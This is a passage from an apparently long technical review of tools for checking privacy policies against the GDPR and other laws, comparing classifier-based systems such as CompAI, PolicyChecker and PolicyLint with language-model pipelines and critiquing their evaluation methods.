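Only five of the 23 criteria apply unconditionally. They cover the company's identity, its contact details, its purposes, the retention period and a core set of users' rights. For duties that depend on the company's situation, the lawyers asked for a questionnaire. Its six questions include whether the company plans to send data outside Europe and whether anyone else will receive the data. The person answering should ideally know both the law and the company. That is reasonable for a law firm checking a client's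 policy, but a regulator checking thousands of policies would have to send out the questionnaire or guess the answers.

CompAI labels each sentence using trained classifiers, its similarity to labelled examples, and keywords. It then checks the label against the neighbouring sentences. For example, a sentence about transferring personal data to Japan can be mislabelled as stating the right to transfer one's data to another service. If none of the eight sentences on either side mentions a user's right, the program removes the label.

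In a test on 48 policies, CompAI found 300 of 334 problems and raised 23 false alarms, for a precision of 92.9% and a recall of 89.8%. A version that used only keywords found 174 and raised 82 false alarms. Keywords work badly for requirements such as naming the recipients of data, because no list can include every organisation that a policy might name. The same keyword can also relate to several requirements, as "protect" may signal a passage about security, the data protection officer or safeguards for transfers abroad.

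These results are impressive for a tool without a language model, but they only measure how well CompAI read the policies. The test assumed that every duty in the questionnaire applied to every company, so it didn't check whether CompAI could tell which duties applied, which is the hardest part of handling conditional duties. Of the 300 problems that CompAI found, 90 were missing names or contact details for an EU representative. Only companies outside the EU need a representative, and some of the 48 companies were probably inside it. Without the two criteria about representatives, CompAI found 210 of 244 problems, or 86%.

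Other teams tried to check policies without a questionnaire. *Have You been Properly Notified?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presents AutoCompliance, a web tool trained on the PPGDPR corpus that classifies each sentence and then applies rules drawn from Article 13. *PolicyChecker* (Xiang, Pei and Yue, 2023) covers Articles 13 and 14, including the duties that apply only under certain conditions. Its program uses rules about who does what to which data.

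PolicyChecker examined 205,973 privacy policies from the UK Google Play store and found that 163,068 described collecting data. Of those, 99.3% failed to meet at least one requirement. In CompAI's test, all 48 policies had at least one problem. If nearly every policy fails, a regulator needs another way to decide which ones to pursue. PolicyChecker also analyzed only the text, so a company that sent data abroad without mentioning it could avoid being checked against the requirements on transfers.

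### The CLAUDETTE study

The CLAUDETTE project, led by legal scholars and computer scientists in Italy, tried to check more than completeness. It worked with BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and published its first results in July 2018, weeks after the GDPR took effect. In *Claudette meets GDPR*, Contissa, Docter and colleagues (2018) examined the policies of 14 online services, including Google, Facebook, Amazon and Netflix, to see whether each policy gave all the required information, used clear language and described fair processing.

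The researchers judged that none of the 14 policies met the GDPR's requirements. They marked 1,240 of the 3,658 sentences (34%) as potentially problematic, for describing a doubtful practice or giving too little information, and 401 (11%) as unclear. These figures describe what people found in the policies, not the software's error rates. The team also trained classifiers on the marked sentences and concluded that computers could do much of the task given a large enough dataset, which is about as much as an experiment on 14 policies could support.

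### Errors that kept coming back

Unusual phrasing caused programs to miss some statements and wrongly detect others. Story and colleagues found that MAPS missed a passage about web beacons (tiny images that track visitors) because the policy called them "clear gifs". In another policy, MAPS misclassified "co-location facility", a building that houses computer servers, as a statement about users' location. CompAI did badly on the requirement to say whether people must provide their data and what happens if they don't, with precision and recall both about 77%. Companies usually express this as a conditional sentence, which can take many forms.

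The programs had few examples of rare statements to learn from. Only five of the 100 policies in the MAPS test set said that third parties could access users' phone numbers. MAPS reported this statement in nine policies, correctly in two. CompAI relied on keywords for its most specific kinds of information because it had so few examples of them. The researchers left two kinds out of the test because they had no examples of them.

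Some policies spread a single disclosure over several passages. A list can separate the words "we may share" from the thing shared, so Polisis attaches the introductory sentence to each long item. Linking a practice to a choice described pages later is harder. Harkous and colleagues had this problem when they compared their icons with those of Disconnect, a privacy company that used data from TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices. Most of Disconnect's icons were yellow, meaning users could opt out of unexpected collection or use of their data.

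Polisis produced far fewer yellow icons than Disconnect when the rule required every relevant passage to offer a choice. Requiring only one such passage raised the number slightly. The results came close to Disconnect's only when an opt-out anywhere in the policy counted, even if it concerned something else. The researchers read the policies and found that companies usually described choices in a separate section, and that these choices covered only a small part of the data collected. They suspected that TRUSTe had been too lenient, although some policies may also have changed between the two analyses. Either way, a program that labels passages one by one can't determine whether an opt-out in one section applies to advertising described in another.

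Many checks failed before any classifier ran. Zimmeck and colleagues built MAPS to follow links, open pages in a real browser and test whether each page was a privacy policy. That last test was 99% accurate on 100 documents, but for 31% of the apps with a policy link, the system found nothing it could analyse. Some of these links were dead or led to unrelated pages, while others led to real policies in languages other than English. Story and colleagues report that 35.3% of apps had a policy, and note that this counts only policies in English. Covering only English is a serious limit for a tool meant to enforce the GDPR, since the EU has 24 official languages.

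### Why a missing statement is harder to check

A completeness check is mostly meant to find what a policy leaves out, but developers usually train and score the underlying classifiers on what it contains. CompAI's results for retention show how different performance on these two tasks can look. The table gives the number of test policies in each group.

| | Policy states how long data are kept | Policy does not |
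|---|---|---|
| CompAI found a statement | 36 | 2 |
| CompAI found none | 2 | 8 |

Precision and recall are both 95% (36 of 38) for finding retention statements and 80% (8 of 10) for finding policies without one. The same four errors lower both scores, but they lower the second more because fewer policies lack the statement. With only ten such policies, the 80% is a rough estimate, and one more error would move it by several points.

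Length makes the problem worse, because the program has to be right about every sentence in a policy to recognise a gap, but only about one to recognise a disclosure. The Luxembourg policies average about 85 sentences. If a classifier wrongly detects a retention statement in 1% of sentences, and its errors are independent, it will make at least one such error in 57% of the policies that have no retention statement, and the report will omit the gap each time.

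Detecting something that isn't in a policy can also cause CompAI to raise a false alarm, because some duties are conditional. If it wrongly classifies a policy as relying on a contract as its legal basis, it will require a right to data portability that the policy may not need to mention. False detections led to 42 of the 57 errors in CompAI's final reports.

People find absence harder to verify too. When CompAI finds a statement, its report quotes the sentence, and a lawyer can judge it in seconds. If the report lists a statement as "not found", the lawyer has to search the whole policy to confirm that. Labelled corpora have the same weakness, because annotators who overlook a statement record it as absent.

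A high F1 score for recognising that a policy does not mention a practice can be misleading, because most policies don't mention most of the practices. Story and colleagues argue, correctly, that MAPS should be judged on this ability, since its flags depend on it, and they report scores of between 78% and 100%. For third parties' access to phone numbers, MAPS scored 95%, but a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 97%. By the published counts, that program would have beaten MAPS on 11 of the 34 practices. MAPS did much better than the program on common practices, such as the company's own collection of email addresses, which 80 of the 100 policies mentioned.

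### Scores on familiar documents

All three teams tested their tools on policies kept out of the training data, which guards against rewarding a tool for memorising its examples. But each team drew its training and test policies from the same collection, so the scores measure how well a tool handles more policies of the same kind.

The MAPS policies all came from apps with more than 5 million installs. Zimmeck and colleagues then applied the classifiers to more than a million apps, most of them far less popular. A large company's legal department probably reviewed its policy, while a hobbyist may have copied one from a website or written it quickly. The test set contained no hobbyists' policies, so its scores don't measure how well MAPS performed on them.

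CompAI's collection was even narrower. All 234 policies came from the investment-fund industry, and Linklaters supplied about 60% of them. Lawyers reuse wording, so a random split is likely to put nearly identical sentences in both the training and the test policies. Amaral Cejas acknowledges that using one industry limits how far the results generalize. The checklist should still apply in other industries because the researchers derived it from the GDPR, but the classifiers may not.

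A fairer test would use newly labeled policies from companies, industries and years that the developers had not seen. It would cost more, since lawyers or law students would have to label the policies, and the scores would probably be lower. It still wouldn't show what happens once companies know how the checker works. Harkous and colleagues warn that someone could mislead Polisis by swapping words for synonyms that its embeddings place far apart. The program might then label the policy differently even though its meaning to a human reader hadn't changed.

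## Language models as reviewers of privacy policies

A language model can check a privacy policy without first being trained on labelled policies. The user writes the legal criterion in ordinary language and puts it into a prompt with all or part of the policy. The model returns a verdict and, if the prompt asks for it, the passage that supports the verdict. An invented prompt for retention might read:

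> Does this passage state how long the company keeps personal data, or the criteria it uses to decide? Answer yes or no, and copy the supporting words. A promise to keep data only "as long as necessary" does not count.

Given "We delete your account data six months after you close your account", the model should answer yes and copy the sentence. The last line of the prompt addresses vague wording that a simpler checklist would accept. Adding that line takes a minute, whereas a team with a trained classifier would have to relabel its examples and retrain the classifier.

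The person who writes the prompt now makes the legal judgments that annotators used to make. Researchers still need labelled policies to measure how often the model's verdicts are right.

### A pipeline of several prompts

Asking a model to apply 21 definitions to a long document and mark the exact words that satisfy each one is asking a lot of a single prompt. Cory and colleagues split the job into smaller ones. Their public code, tomcory's *Privacy Policy Annotator*, works roughly as follows:

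1. The program removes menus, footers and other clutter from the web page. A model reads an excerpt of about 200 words and decides whether the document is a privacy policy, which it gets right 99.7% of the time.
2. The program divides the policy into passages and keeps the headings that belong to each one. A table cell containing only "2 years" therefore reaches the model with its column header, "Retention period".
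3. A model predicts which of the 21 requirements the passage addresses.
4. The program looks up material on those requirements and adds it to the next prompt. This includes extracts from the GDPR, legal commentary and, by default, up to two hand-labelled examples per requirement. The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.
5. A model marks the exact words that correspond to each requirement and records whether the policy affirms or denies the practice. In "we do not send data to the United States", it should mark "the United States" as a transfer abroad and record a denial.
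6. In a self-correction step, a model reviews the annotations. It can change a label, remove an annotation, adjust which words it covers or add one that the earlier steps missed.

The third step makes the fifth easier because the model has to apply only one or two definitions at a time. It also introduces a new source of error. If the classifier doesn't label a passage as concerning retention, the annotator never searches it for a retention period, and only the self-correction step can catch the omission.

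Cory and colleagues compared seven models on their 200 hand-labelled policies and on OPP-115. Splitting the task and retrieving relevant material significantly improved accuracy, particularly for well-structured requirements. These requirements presumably include contact details, which look much the same in every policy.

In the earlier version of the system, which had only the annotation and correction stages, Cory and colleagues found that models tended to mark too little. Having the model review its own work raised recall but lowered precision. That tradeoff may suit someone building a corpus, since a person can delete a wrong label quickly, but it is worse for a completeness check, where a single false annotation can make a policy appear to contain a statement it lacks.

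A lawyer also needs to check the retrieved examples. One of the examples in tomcory's list of requirements for the right to complain to a supervisory authority is "You may lodge a complaint by contacting us". That sentence sends the user to the company, but the GDPR requires the company to tell people they can complain to the regulator. A model that followed the example would pass a policy that mentions only the company's own complaints desk.

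### Thirty-four questions for 4,896 websites

Xie and colleagues used a simpler method on a much larger scale. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on their own computers. For each of their 34 clauses, they used a prompt based on the wording of the laws to have the model check whether a passage covered the required content and extract the relevant text. The model often missed statements when given whole policies, so they split each policy at its headings into pieces of at most 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

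The average F1 score was 0.94. Older methods averaged 0.74 on the clauses for which earlier research had published comparable results. The score for retention rose from 0.71 to 0.97 on one corpus and from 0.82 to 0.96 on another. The lowest scores were 0.84, for data sources and contact information. On inspection, the weaker results seemed to come mainly from clauses that companies can satisfy with many different or ambiguous wordings.

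The team also tested whether the model could identify which types of data a company collects and which it shares. Each prompt covered both the type of data and the party collecting or receiving it, whereas MAPS had used separate classifiers and could match data with the wrong party. The average F1 was 0.88 for collection and 0.89 for sharing. The model did worse on some purposes of sharing, scoring only 0.54 at recognising that a company shares data for personalisation.

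In August 2024 the team collected policies from the most popular websites and from large American and European companies, then ran the model on 4,896 domains. The table gives the F1 score for six of the clauses and the share of sites on which the model found each one.

| Clause | F1 | All sites | Large EU companies | Large US companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention period | 0.96–0.97 | 74% | 90% | 82% |
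| Right to complain to a regulator | 0.95 | 57% | 87% | 60% |
| Right to withdraw consent | 0.91 | 56% | 78% | 56% |
| Transfers abroad | 1.00 | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Automated decision-making | 0.94 | 35% | 49% | 43% |
| No discrimination against people who use their rights | 0.99 | 34% | 11% | 61% |

Only California requires the last clause, and only the GDPR requires the other five. Most differences between European and American companies are what one would expect if companies write their policies with local law in mind.

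Xie and colleagues did not judge whether any site broke the law, because they had not worked out which laws applied to it. Their results could still help a regulator choose which policies to check. The GDPR applies to practically every large EU company, and the model found no retention statement in the policies of about 23 of the 231 such companies in the sample. Some of the 23 will be the model's mistakes, but a lawyer could read all of them in a few days. That list is more useful than PolicyChecker's finding that 99.3% of the policies it assessed failed at least one requirement.

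The figure for transfers abroad looks suspiciously high. Only the GDPR requires a statement about these transfers, yet the model found one on 94% of all sites, compared with 57% for the right to complain. Xie and colleagues suggest that companies mention transfers as part of describing their data practices in general. This is plausible, since many American companies warn foreign visitors that their data will go to the United States.

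False detections could also explain part of it. The team tested each clause on single passages, but the percentages describe whole policies. For transfers, the model made no mistakes on the test's 50 passages without the statement, but with only 50 passages, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, a model that reads ten passages per policy would wrongly find a statement in nearly half of the policies that lack one. A test on a few dozen complete policies would have shown whether this was happening.

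### The older tools against general-purpose models

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used complete policies, though only ten of them. The policies belonged to leading free apps on Google Play in January 2026, including TikTok, WhatsApp and ChatGPT, and totaled 52,601 words. The researchers read them and wrote an answer key, then ran two of the older GDPR checkers, AutoCompliance and PolicyChecker, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

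Each model received two prompts for each task. The bare prompt described the task and the output format. The detailed prompt added the legal requirements and the definitions that the older tool used. These are the F1 scores:

| | AutoCompliance's task | PolicyChecker's task |
|---|---|---|
| The original tool | 48% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.2, bare prompt | 94% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed prompt | 92% | 89.4% |
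| Gemini 2.5 Pro, bare prompt | 85% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt | 90% | 89.9% |

AutoCompliance checks whether a policy contains the items required by Article 13 of the GDPR. The models needed little help with this, probably because their training data included the GDPR and much commentary on it. PolicyChecker's task is more detailed. It also covers Article 14, and it distinguishes between statements that every policy must contain, statements that depend on the circumstances, and failures to give a legal basis. With a bare prompt, GPT-5.2 did worse than a rule-based program from 2023. Adding definitions to the prompt raised its precision from 67% to 94.3% and its recall from 83.8% to 91.8%.

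Part of that gain came from giving the model the same scheme that the researchers' answer key followed. This is reasonable, because a regulator would also have to define its terms before using a model and would want the model to apply those definitions. But a score of 90% then means that the model agreed with one research team's reading of the GDPR about nine times in ten, and another team might read it differently.

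One of the paper's examples shows how much can depend on that reading. A company's policy said it would "verify your identity before granting you access" to personal information. AutoCompliance found no right of access there, while the models did, and Aryal and colleagues counted the models as correct. A strict lawyer might side with AutoCompliance, because Article 13 obliges the company to tell people that the right exists, and a remark about identity checks only implies it. Models are good at picking up implications, which helps someone who wants to know what a company does but is less useful for checking whether the company has said it clearly.

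AutoCompliance dates from 2021, and its 48% came from a test on policies written years later by companies with large legal departments. The published figures imply that about a quarter of the judgments in this test were positive. Popular apps' policies usually cover most of Article 13, so a positive presumably meant that a required item was missing. If so, AutoCompliance missed 60% of the gaps, while GPT-5.2 with the bare prompt missed none.

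PolicyChecker's published F1 of 68.7% is presumably an average over policies or categories, because its overall precision of 73.3% and recall of 83.9% would give an F1 of 78%. The best models would score about 93% when F1 is calculated from overall precision and recall, so their lead would be smaller but still clear.

Ten policies are enough to show that AutoCompliance is obsolete, but too few to rank GPT-5.2 against Gemini or to make the first decimal place of any score reliable. Nearly all of the policies came from well-known services, so the test provides little evidence about how models handle a policy that a hobbyist copied from somewhere else. Developers have released stronger models since January 2026, so the scores may understate the performance a regulator could get today.

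A third compliance task was to find terms that California's privacy law does not define, or that a policy defines differently from the law. For example, a policy might class an IP address as non-personal information. PoliGraph, an older tool that analyses grammar, flagged six cases, four of them correctly. Gemini with the bare prompt flagged 64, about three-quarters of them correctly. GPT-5.2 flagged 149, 79 of them correctly. An official who wants to miss as little as possible would choose GPT-5.2 and accept 70 false alarms from ten policies.

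The older tools still have some advantages. PoliGraph's summaries of which data companies collected and why were right 98.2% of the time, although it found only about half of what was there. It runs on a laptop at no cost per policy, and a programmer can trace a mistake to a particular rule. The whole study cost about $350 in model fees, including repeated and supplementary runs. Aryal and colleagues recommend a hybrid, with rules for the simple checks and models for the passages that need interpretation. A hybrid made good sense at 2026 prices for a study of a million apps, but it makes less sense for a regulator with a few hundred policies, because an hour of a lawyer's time would cost more than the model.

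### Can a model replace the annotators?

If models can label policies as well as law students, researchers could build new corpora very cheaply. Aryal and colleagues tested this on ten policies from OPP-115, using the categories for collection by the company and sharing with third parties. Gemini with the bare prompt came closest to the human labels, with an F1 of 79.4%. It did better on sharing (84.9%) than on collection (74.5%). The researchers suggest this is because companies tend to describe sharing explicitly in its own section, while statements about collection are scattered and often indirect, such as a remark that the support team may ask for more details.

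They compare these scores with the agreement among the original annotators, a kappa of 0.76 for each category, and conclude that using Gemini is equivalent to adding another annotator. This comparison is weaker than it looks because kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement and F1 does not, so an F1 of 76% and a kappa of 0.76 are different levels of performance. The kappa also measures how well the student annotators agreed with one another, while the F1 measures how well Gemini matched their combined labels.

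Another problem with testing language models on OPP-115 is that it has been public since 2016, so its labels may be in the models' training data and their answers could be partly memorised. *Overcoming Language Barriers* (Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino) cites this risk as a reason for labelling new policies.

### Four languages and two laws

Almost all of the research so far concerns policies in English. Xie and colleagues excluded nearly half of the domains they visited because the site or its policy was in another language. Nenadic and colleagues studied Switzerland, where many privacy policies are written in German, French or Italian, and many sites also publish in English. They labelled 120 policies, 30 in each of the four languages, and checked them with GPT-5 without translating them.

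Their method differs from Xie's in almost every way. GPT-5 received the whole policy at once and answered all the questions in a single response. The prompt contained the human annotators' instructions, including rules for difficult cases, with examples of correct and incorrect answers. Software had first replaced names and other identifying details with placeholders, so that prior information about a company could not affect the model's answers.

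Most F1 scores were above 0.90 in all four languages, including those for the rights to erasure and portability and the right to complain to a regulator. The older finding that models miss statements in long documents may therefore matter less with newer models, although the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the difference in results.

The exceptions were the company's identity and contact details, which fell to 0.83 in French, and automated decision-making:

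| Language | F1 for automated decision-making |
|---|---|
| German | 0.73 |
| French | 0.73 |
| English | 0.60 |
| Italian | 0.33 |

These four numbers are very unstable. Only 15 of the 120 policies, three or four per language, mentioned automated decisions, so one mistake can change a score a lot. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.40 higher than GPT-5 in English, probably because of one or two policies. Companies have to mention automated decisions only if they make them, so the statement will be rare in any random sample. A useful test would have to deliberately include policies that contain it.

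People also had difficulty with the question on identity and contact details. In the trial round, the annotators' alpha was 0.67 on this question, compared with 0.93 on the right to complain. It was also only 0.67 on whether a text was a privacy policy at all. The placeholders may have made the model's task harder, since it had to decide whether a policy identified the company after software had removed the name.

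The team excluded retention because the answer isn't a simple yes or no, and dropped a question about data protection officers because policies used inconsistent terms for them. Xie and colleagues had likewise left out legitimate interests as too ambiguous. Leaving out requirements that are hard to score is sensible for researchers who want reliable measurements, but it also raises the average score. A regulator enforcing all of Article 13 should expect lower scores on the omitted parts.

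A lawyer on the team reviewed every case in which GPT-5 and the human annotator disagreed. In 21 cases the annotator was clearly wrong, including seven that came from one misclassified document. In one policy, for example, the annotator had overlooked a sentence about "solely automated processing" that cited the relevant article of the GDPR. These errors affected less than 2% of the labels, and GPT-5 still did well when scored against the uncorrected labels.

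Having an expert recheck the human labels that a model disagrees with is a good use of the model, because those labels are the most likely to be wrong. It also biases the final score in the model's favour, since correcting a human error in a disputed case always turns a disagreement into an agreement. If the person and the model made the same mistake, nobody rechecked the label, and the benchmark counts it as a success. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements would show how often that happens.

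The same label can have different legal consequences under Swiss and EU law. Both give people the right to have their data erased, but only the GDPR requires a privacy policy to mention it. If GPT-5 finds no such statement, the policy has a gap under EU law but may be lawful in Switzerland. The model's answer to "does the policy mention erasure?" is correct in both cases. The legal conclusion has to come from a separate rule that accounts for which law applies to the company.

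Nenadic and colleagues used the system to measure how privacy policies changed when Switzerland revised its privacy law in September 2023, comparing policies from a few days before the revision with policies from a month after it. On sites aimed mainly at Swiss users, the share of policies containing each statement rose by between 2.4 and 6.7 percentage points, except for the purposes of processing, which most policies already gave. On sites in neighbouring EU countries, each share changed by less than one percentage point.

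An imperfect model is better suited to measuring a trend like this than to accusing individual companies. If it misses 5% of statements in both August and October, the errors largely cancel out when researchers subtract one month's figure from the other. But a company whose statement the model missed could be wrongly accused of omitting it.

In the same study, 18% of the local Swiss sites openly used an automated policy generator, a service that drafts a policy from a template. Generated policies had disclosure rates up to 15 percentage points higher. A company can therefore pass more of these checks by using a standard text that is free or costs around $100 a year, whether or not the text describes what the company does with data.

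### How much the prompt matters

Including definitions in the prompt raised GPT-5.2's score by 29 points on PolicyChecker's task but lowered it by two points on AutoCompliance's task. Definitions seem to help most when the legal test involves distinctions that the model would not draw by itself, such as between compulsory and conditional statements.

Adding definitions to a labelling task can shift the balance between missed statements and wrong labels. When Aryal and colleagues did this for the OPP-115 task, Gemini found more of the statements about collection, and its recall rose from 72.4% to 80%. But a larger share of its labels were wrong, and its precision fell from 76.6% to 66.7%. The F1 score dropped by only about two points, so someone who looked at that score alone might conclude that little had changed.

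Evidence on whether examples in a prompt improve results is mixed. Nenadic and colleagues included them because earlier research had found them helpful. Xie and colleagues tried examples and step-by-step reasoning, but found little improvement and sometimes worse results. In Aryal's contradiction test, one worked example made no consistent difference. The teams used different models and tasks, so there is probably no general rule, and each prompt needs its own test on labelled policies.

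That makes it tempting to keep adjusting the prompt until the score looks good. Nenadic and colleagues guarded against this by finishing the prompt before they ran the full test. A regulator would need to do the same, and should keep some labelled policies that the people writing the prompts never see.

A regulator learns less from repeating a prompt than from rewording it. Xie and colleagues turned off random variation in the model's output, and Nenadic and colleagues saw no instability when they repeated identical requests during development. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. It would be better to word the question two or three ways and send the policy to a lawyer when the answers differ. This resembles recording that two out of three law students found a disclosure, except that one model's three answers are less independent than three people's.

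The model can also change. Nenadic and colleagues requested GPT-5 under a name that pointed to the latest version, and recorded which dated version produced the answers. Without that record, nobody could repeat the check after an update. A company that receives a notice of a potential compliance issue might reasonably ask for the prompt, the model version and the output. Downloadable models like the one Xie and colleagues used make this easier, because the regulator can keep a copy.

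### Whether a quotation makes a verdict checkable

The request for the supporting passage is probably the most useful line in these prompts. A simple program can reject any quotation that isn't in the policy, and a person can read the remaining ones and decide whether they meet the requirement. The older tools often gave only a final answer. Aryal and colleagues found it much easier to work out why a language model's summary differed from their own than why PoliGraph's did.

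The sentences that models quote from a policy are usually real. In the contradiction test, between 92% and 98% of the quoted sentences closely matched the policy, depending on the model and prompt. Of the remaining quotations, those the researchers examined were shortened or merged sentences, and none were invented. Yet most of the contradictions the models reported were false, because the models copied the text correctly but misjudged its meaning. Searching the policy for the quoted words cannot detect this kind of error.

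A sentence that really appears in a policy can also mislead when read alone. A policy may say "We delete your data after six months" and then make an exception for payment records two paragraphs later. The reviewer should see the surrounding text, preferably before reading the model's explanation. Aryal and colleagues assessed each result without consulting the model's reasons. This is good practice because a tired reviewer may accept a doubtful verdict if the explanation is fluent.

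When a statement is missing, the model has nothing to quote, so a lawyer still has to search the policy, as with CompAI's reports. Asking the model for the nearest candidates would partly solve this. It could return the sentence about keeping data "as long as necessary" and explain that it gives no usable criterion. The lawyer could then confirm the gap by reading one sentence, or notice that the model had been too strict. If the model found no candidates, searching the policy for words such as "retain", "store" and "delete" would be a quick second check.

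Researchers can also use extracted passages to investigate questions they hadn't planned to ask. Xie and colleagues converted the last-update dates their model had extracted into a standard format. One company's policy dated from 2002, and another site gave the date as 31 February 2022. Neither date proves a breach of the GDPR, but both suggest that nobody at either company has read its policy carefully for some time.

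### Policies written for models to read

In *Make Privacy Policies Longer and Appoint LLM Readers*, Przemysław Pałka and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on the CLAUDETTE project, argue that the law requires privacy policies to be both complete and readable, but a policy that describes every use of data precisely is too long for people to read. Length matters much less if people can put their questions to a language model, so they propose that the law require full and unambiguous policies and let models find the answers.

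They drafted policies in this style and tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 2, both now very old, could answer questions about them. They also had legal experts and language models examine real policies. They considered the results good enough to recommend changing data-protection law.

The proposal is attractive to regulators because a policy that names every recipient and gives a retention period for each type of data contains many more statements that someone could check and find false. The proposal would also avoid the weakness of P3P, an abandoned machine-readable standard whose fixed codes could express only what its designers had anticipated. Policies are already long. Xie and colleagues found a median length of 4,820 words among the thousand most popular sites, and Microsoft's policy had 50,409 words.

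The most immediate objection is that Article 12 of the GDPR requires privacy information to be concise and easy to understand, and a policy that people can use only with software would be hard to reconcile with that. A short summary for people and a full version for models might satisfy both aims, but the two could conflict, and someone would have to decide which one binds the company.

Vague drafting is a harder problem than length. Models can find a precise statement in a long document fairly reliably, but they cannot extract a retention period that the company never decided on. A company's lawyers often have reasons to be vague, unlike researchers who set out to write a clear policy. If the law simply demanded more text, many companies would probably supply more vague text.

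Longer policies would also make people more dependent on the model's answer. Someone who doubts a verdict on a two-page policy can read the policy, but with 50,000 words they would have to trust the model's quotation and would have no practical way to confirm that something was missing. Companies could also test their drafts against the popular models and revise them until the answers were favourable, without changing how they handle data.

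## Detecting contradictions and vague wording

A privacy policy can pass a completeness check by containing every required statement and still mislead people. It may promise something on the first page and describe the opposite ten pages later, or use wording so loose that it rules nothing out.

### How PolicyLint finds a conflict

Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2019), in *PolicyLint*, built the first tool to look automatically for contradictions inside a single policy. Suppose a policy says "We do not share personal information" in one place and "We share your email address with partners" in another. PolicyLint would handle the pair roughly as follows:

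1. It uses grammar to turn each sentence into a statement with up to four parts: who acts, what they do, which data are involved and who receives them. The second sentence becomes "we, share, email address, partners". The first names no recipient, so this example assumes that it covers all third parties.
2. It rewrites sharing as collection by the recipient. The policy now says that third parties do not collect personal information and that partners collect email addresses.
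3. It looks up the terms in two hierarchies that run from general to specific, one for data and one for recipients. Email addresses come under personal information, and partners come under third parties.
4. It flags the pair, because the policy denies a general practice and admits a specific case of it.

If the policy said that the company shares personal information but not email addresses, the second statement would only narrow the first. PolicyLint records such pairs separately because software is more likely than people to misinterpret them.

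The hierarchies come from the policies themselves. The program infers from a phrase like "demographic information, such as your age and gender" that age and gender are kinds of demographic information. PolicyLint searches thousands of policies for nine such patterns, which fills in relationships that a single policy leaves out. The drawback is that it may evaluate one company's policy using other companies' definitions.

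Andow and colleagues ran the tool on 11,430 policies of popular Android apps and found at least one apparent contradiction in 14.2% of them. One app's policy stated that it did not collect personal information, then added that such information "may be collected in a number of ways". The team traced 59 contradictory policies to three templates. A policy generator can therefore make policies more complete, as in the Swiss study, and still copy the same contradiction into every customer's policy.

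The researchers emailed the companies whose contradictions they had checked. Of the 244 that received the message, 11 replied and three corrected their policies. One company insisted that an email address is personal information only if it contains something identifying, such as the user's name.

### PoliGraph and the false conflicts

Andow and colleagues checked 510 of PolicyLint's flags by hand and rejected 14, for a precision of 97%. In *PoliGraph*, Cui, Trimananda and colleagues (2022) checked 86 of PolicyLint's flags on a different set of policies and rejected 79, for a precision of 8%.

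Some of this gap arises because Andow's team concentrated on a few types of flags, such as policies that deny collecting personal information but admit collecting email addresses. The two teams also defined contradictions differently. When a policy declared that email addresses are not personal information and then said that the company collects them, Andow's team counted a contradiction. Cui's team would call the policy misleading but consistent with its own definitions, and also rejected pairs of sentences about different purposes, people or actions.

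The PoliGraph tool represents a whole privacy policy as a graph in which each type of data and each organisation is a point. One kind of arrow shows that an organisation collects a type of data, and another shows that a general term includes a specific one. To check for contradictions, PoliGraph adds arrows for denials and records the action, the purpose and whether the data belong to children. It treats two statements as conflicting only if all these details are compatible, and it treats a denial that gives no purpose as covering every purpose.

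The table pairs four invented sentences with "We share your email address with partners", on the assumption that the policy lists email addresses as personal information.

| Other sentence in the policy | PolicyLint | PoliGraph |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not share personal information." | Conflict | Conflict |
| "We do not sell personal information." | Conflict | No conflict: different action |
| "We do not share personal information about minors." | Conflict | No conflict: different people |
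| "We do not share personal information when you browse our site." | Conflict | Conflict, probably a false alarm |

PoliGraph relies on each policy's own definitions, so it would not flag even the first pair without the assumption about email addresses. A company could therefore avoid a flag by never explaining what "personal information" includes. PoliGraph has a separate test for definitions that differ from Californian law, and it found them in about a quarter of 5,255 policies. For example, companies described location as non-personal in 123 policies.

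PoliGraph reduced 1,566 of PolicyLint's conflicts to 211. Cui and colleagues read all 211 and confirmed 53 (25%) as real contradictions. Most of the false alarms involved details that the graph does not record. For example, a policy might state that a company doesn't collect data when people visit its site but does when they submit a request. On the smaller test set, PoliGraph removed 68 of 83 pairs, none of which were real contradictions. That is a big improvement, but PoliGraph cannot find contradictions that PolicyLint missed.

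### Language models on ten current policies

This limitation mattered when Aryal and colleagues tried both tools on their ten Google Play policies. PolicyLint flagged five contradictions, all in the policy of the clothing retailer Shein and all false. PoliGraph removed all five, so the older tools found nothing between them. The language models did find real contradictions, along with many more false ones:

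| | Flagged | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, bare prompt | 35 | 6 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2, bare prompt | 44 | 4 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed prompt | 19 | 5 | 26% |

The detailed prompt included PolicyLint's definition of a contradiction, which helped both models avoid flagging superficial differences as contradictions. With the bare prompt, one model flagged WhatsApp's policy for naming an Irish company as the provider for European users and an American company as the contact for privacy questions.

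The 22 correct flags cover 18 different contradictions, because some combinations of model and prompt found the same one. Fifteen of the 18 were found by only one combination, and none were found by all four. Aryal and colleagues conclude that a reviewer should combine several models and prompts. This seems right, but the small overlap also suggests that a fifth combination would have found more. The researchers had no complete list of the contradictions in the ten policies, so the share the models missed is unknown.

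Running all four combinations produced 126 flags, or seven for every real contradiction. That is manageable for a regulator. At five minutes a flag, an official could check all ten policies in about ten and a half hours, and each flag comes with the two sentences to compare. However, the flags would be a poor basis for sending companies automatic warnings.

Some of the "real" contradictions are also debatable. TikTok says in its policy that it does not share personal information for "cross-context behavioral advertising" (adverts based on what people do on other companies' sites and apps). Elsewhere in the policy, it says that it shares information with business partners for purposes including advertising. Aryal and colleagues counted this as a contradiction because the second statement might include behavioural advertising. TikTok could reply that the statement refers to other kinds of advertising,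 and the two statements alone would not prove it wrong.

The two researchers who checked the flags initially agreed on about 90% of them. Most flags were plainly false, so some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. If each researcher accepted about one flag in six, their agreement corrected for chance would be roughly 0.65, close to the 0.64 that the law students reached for location collection in OPP-115.

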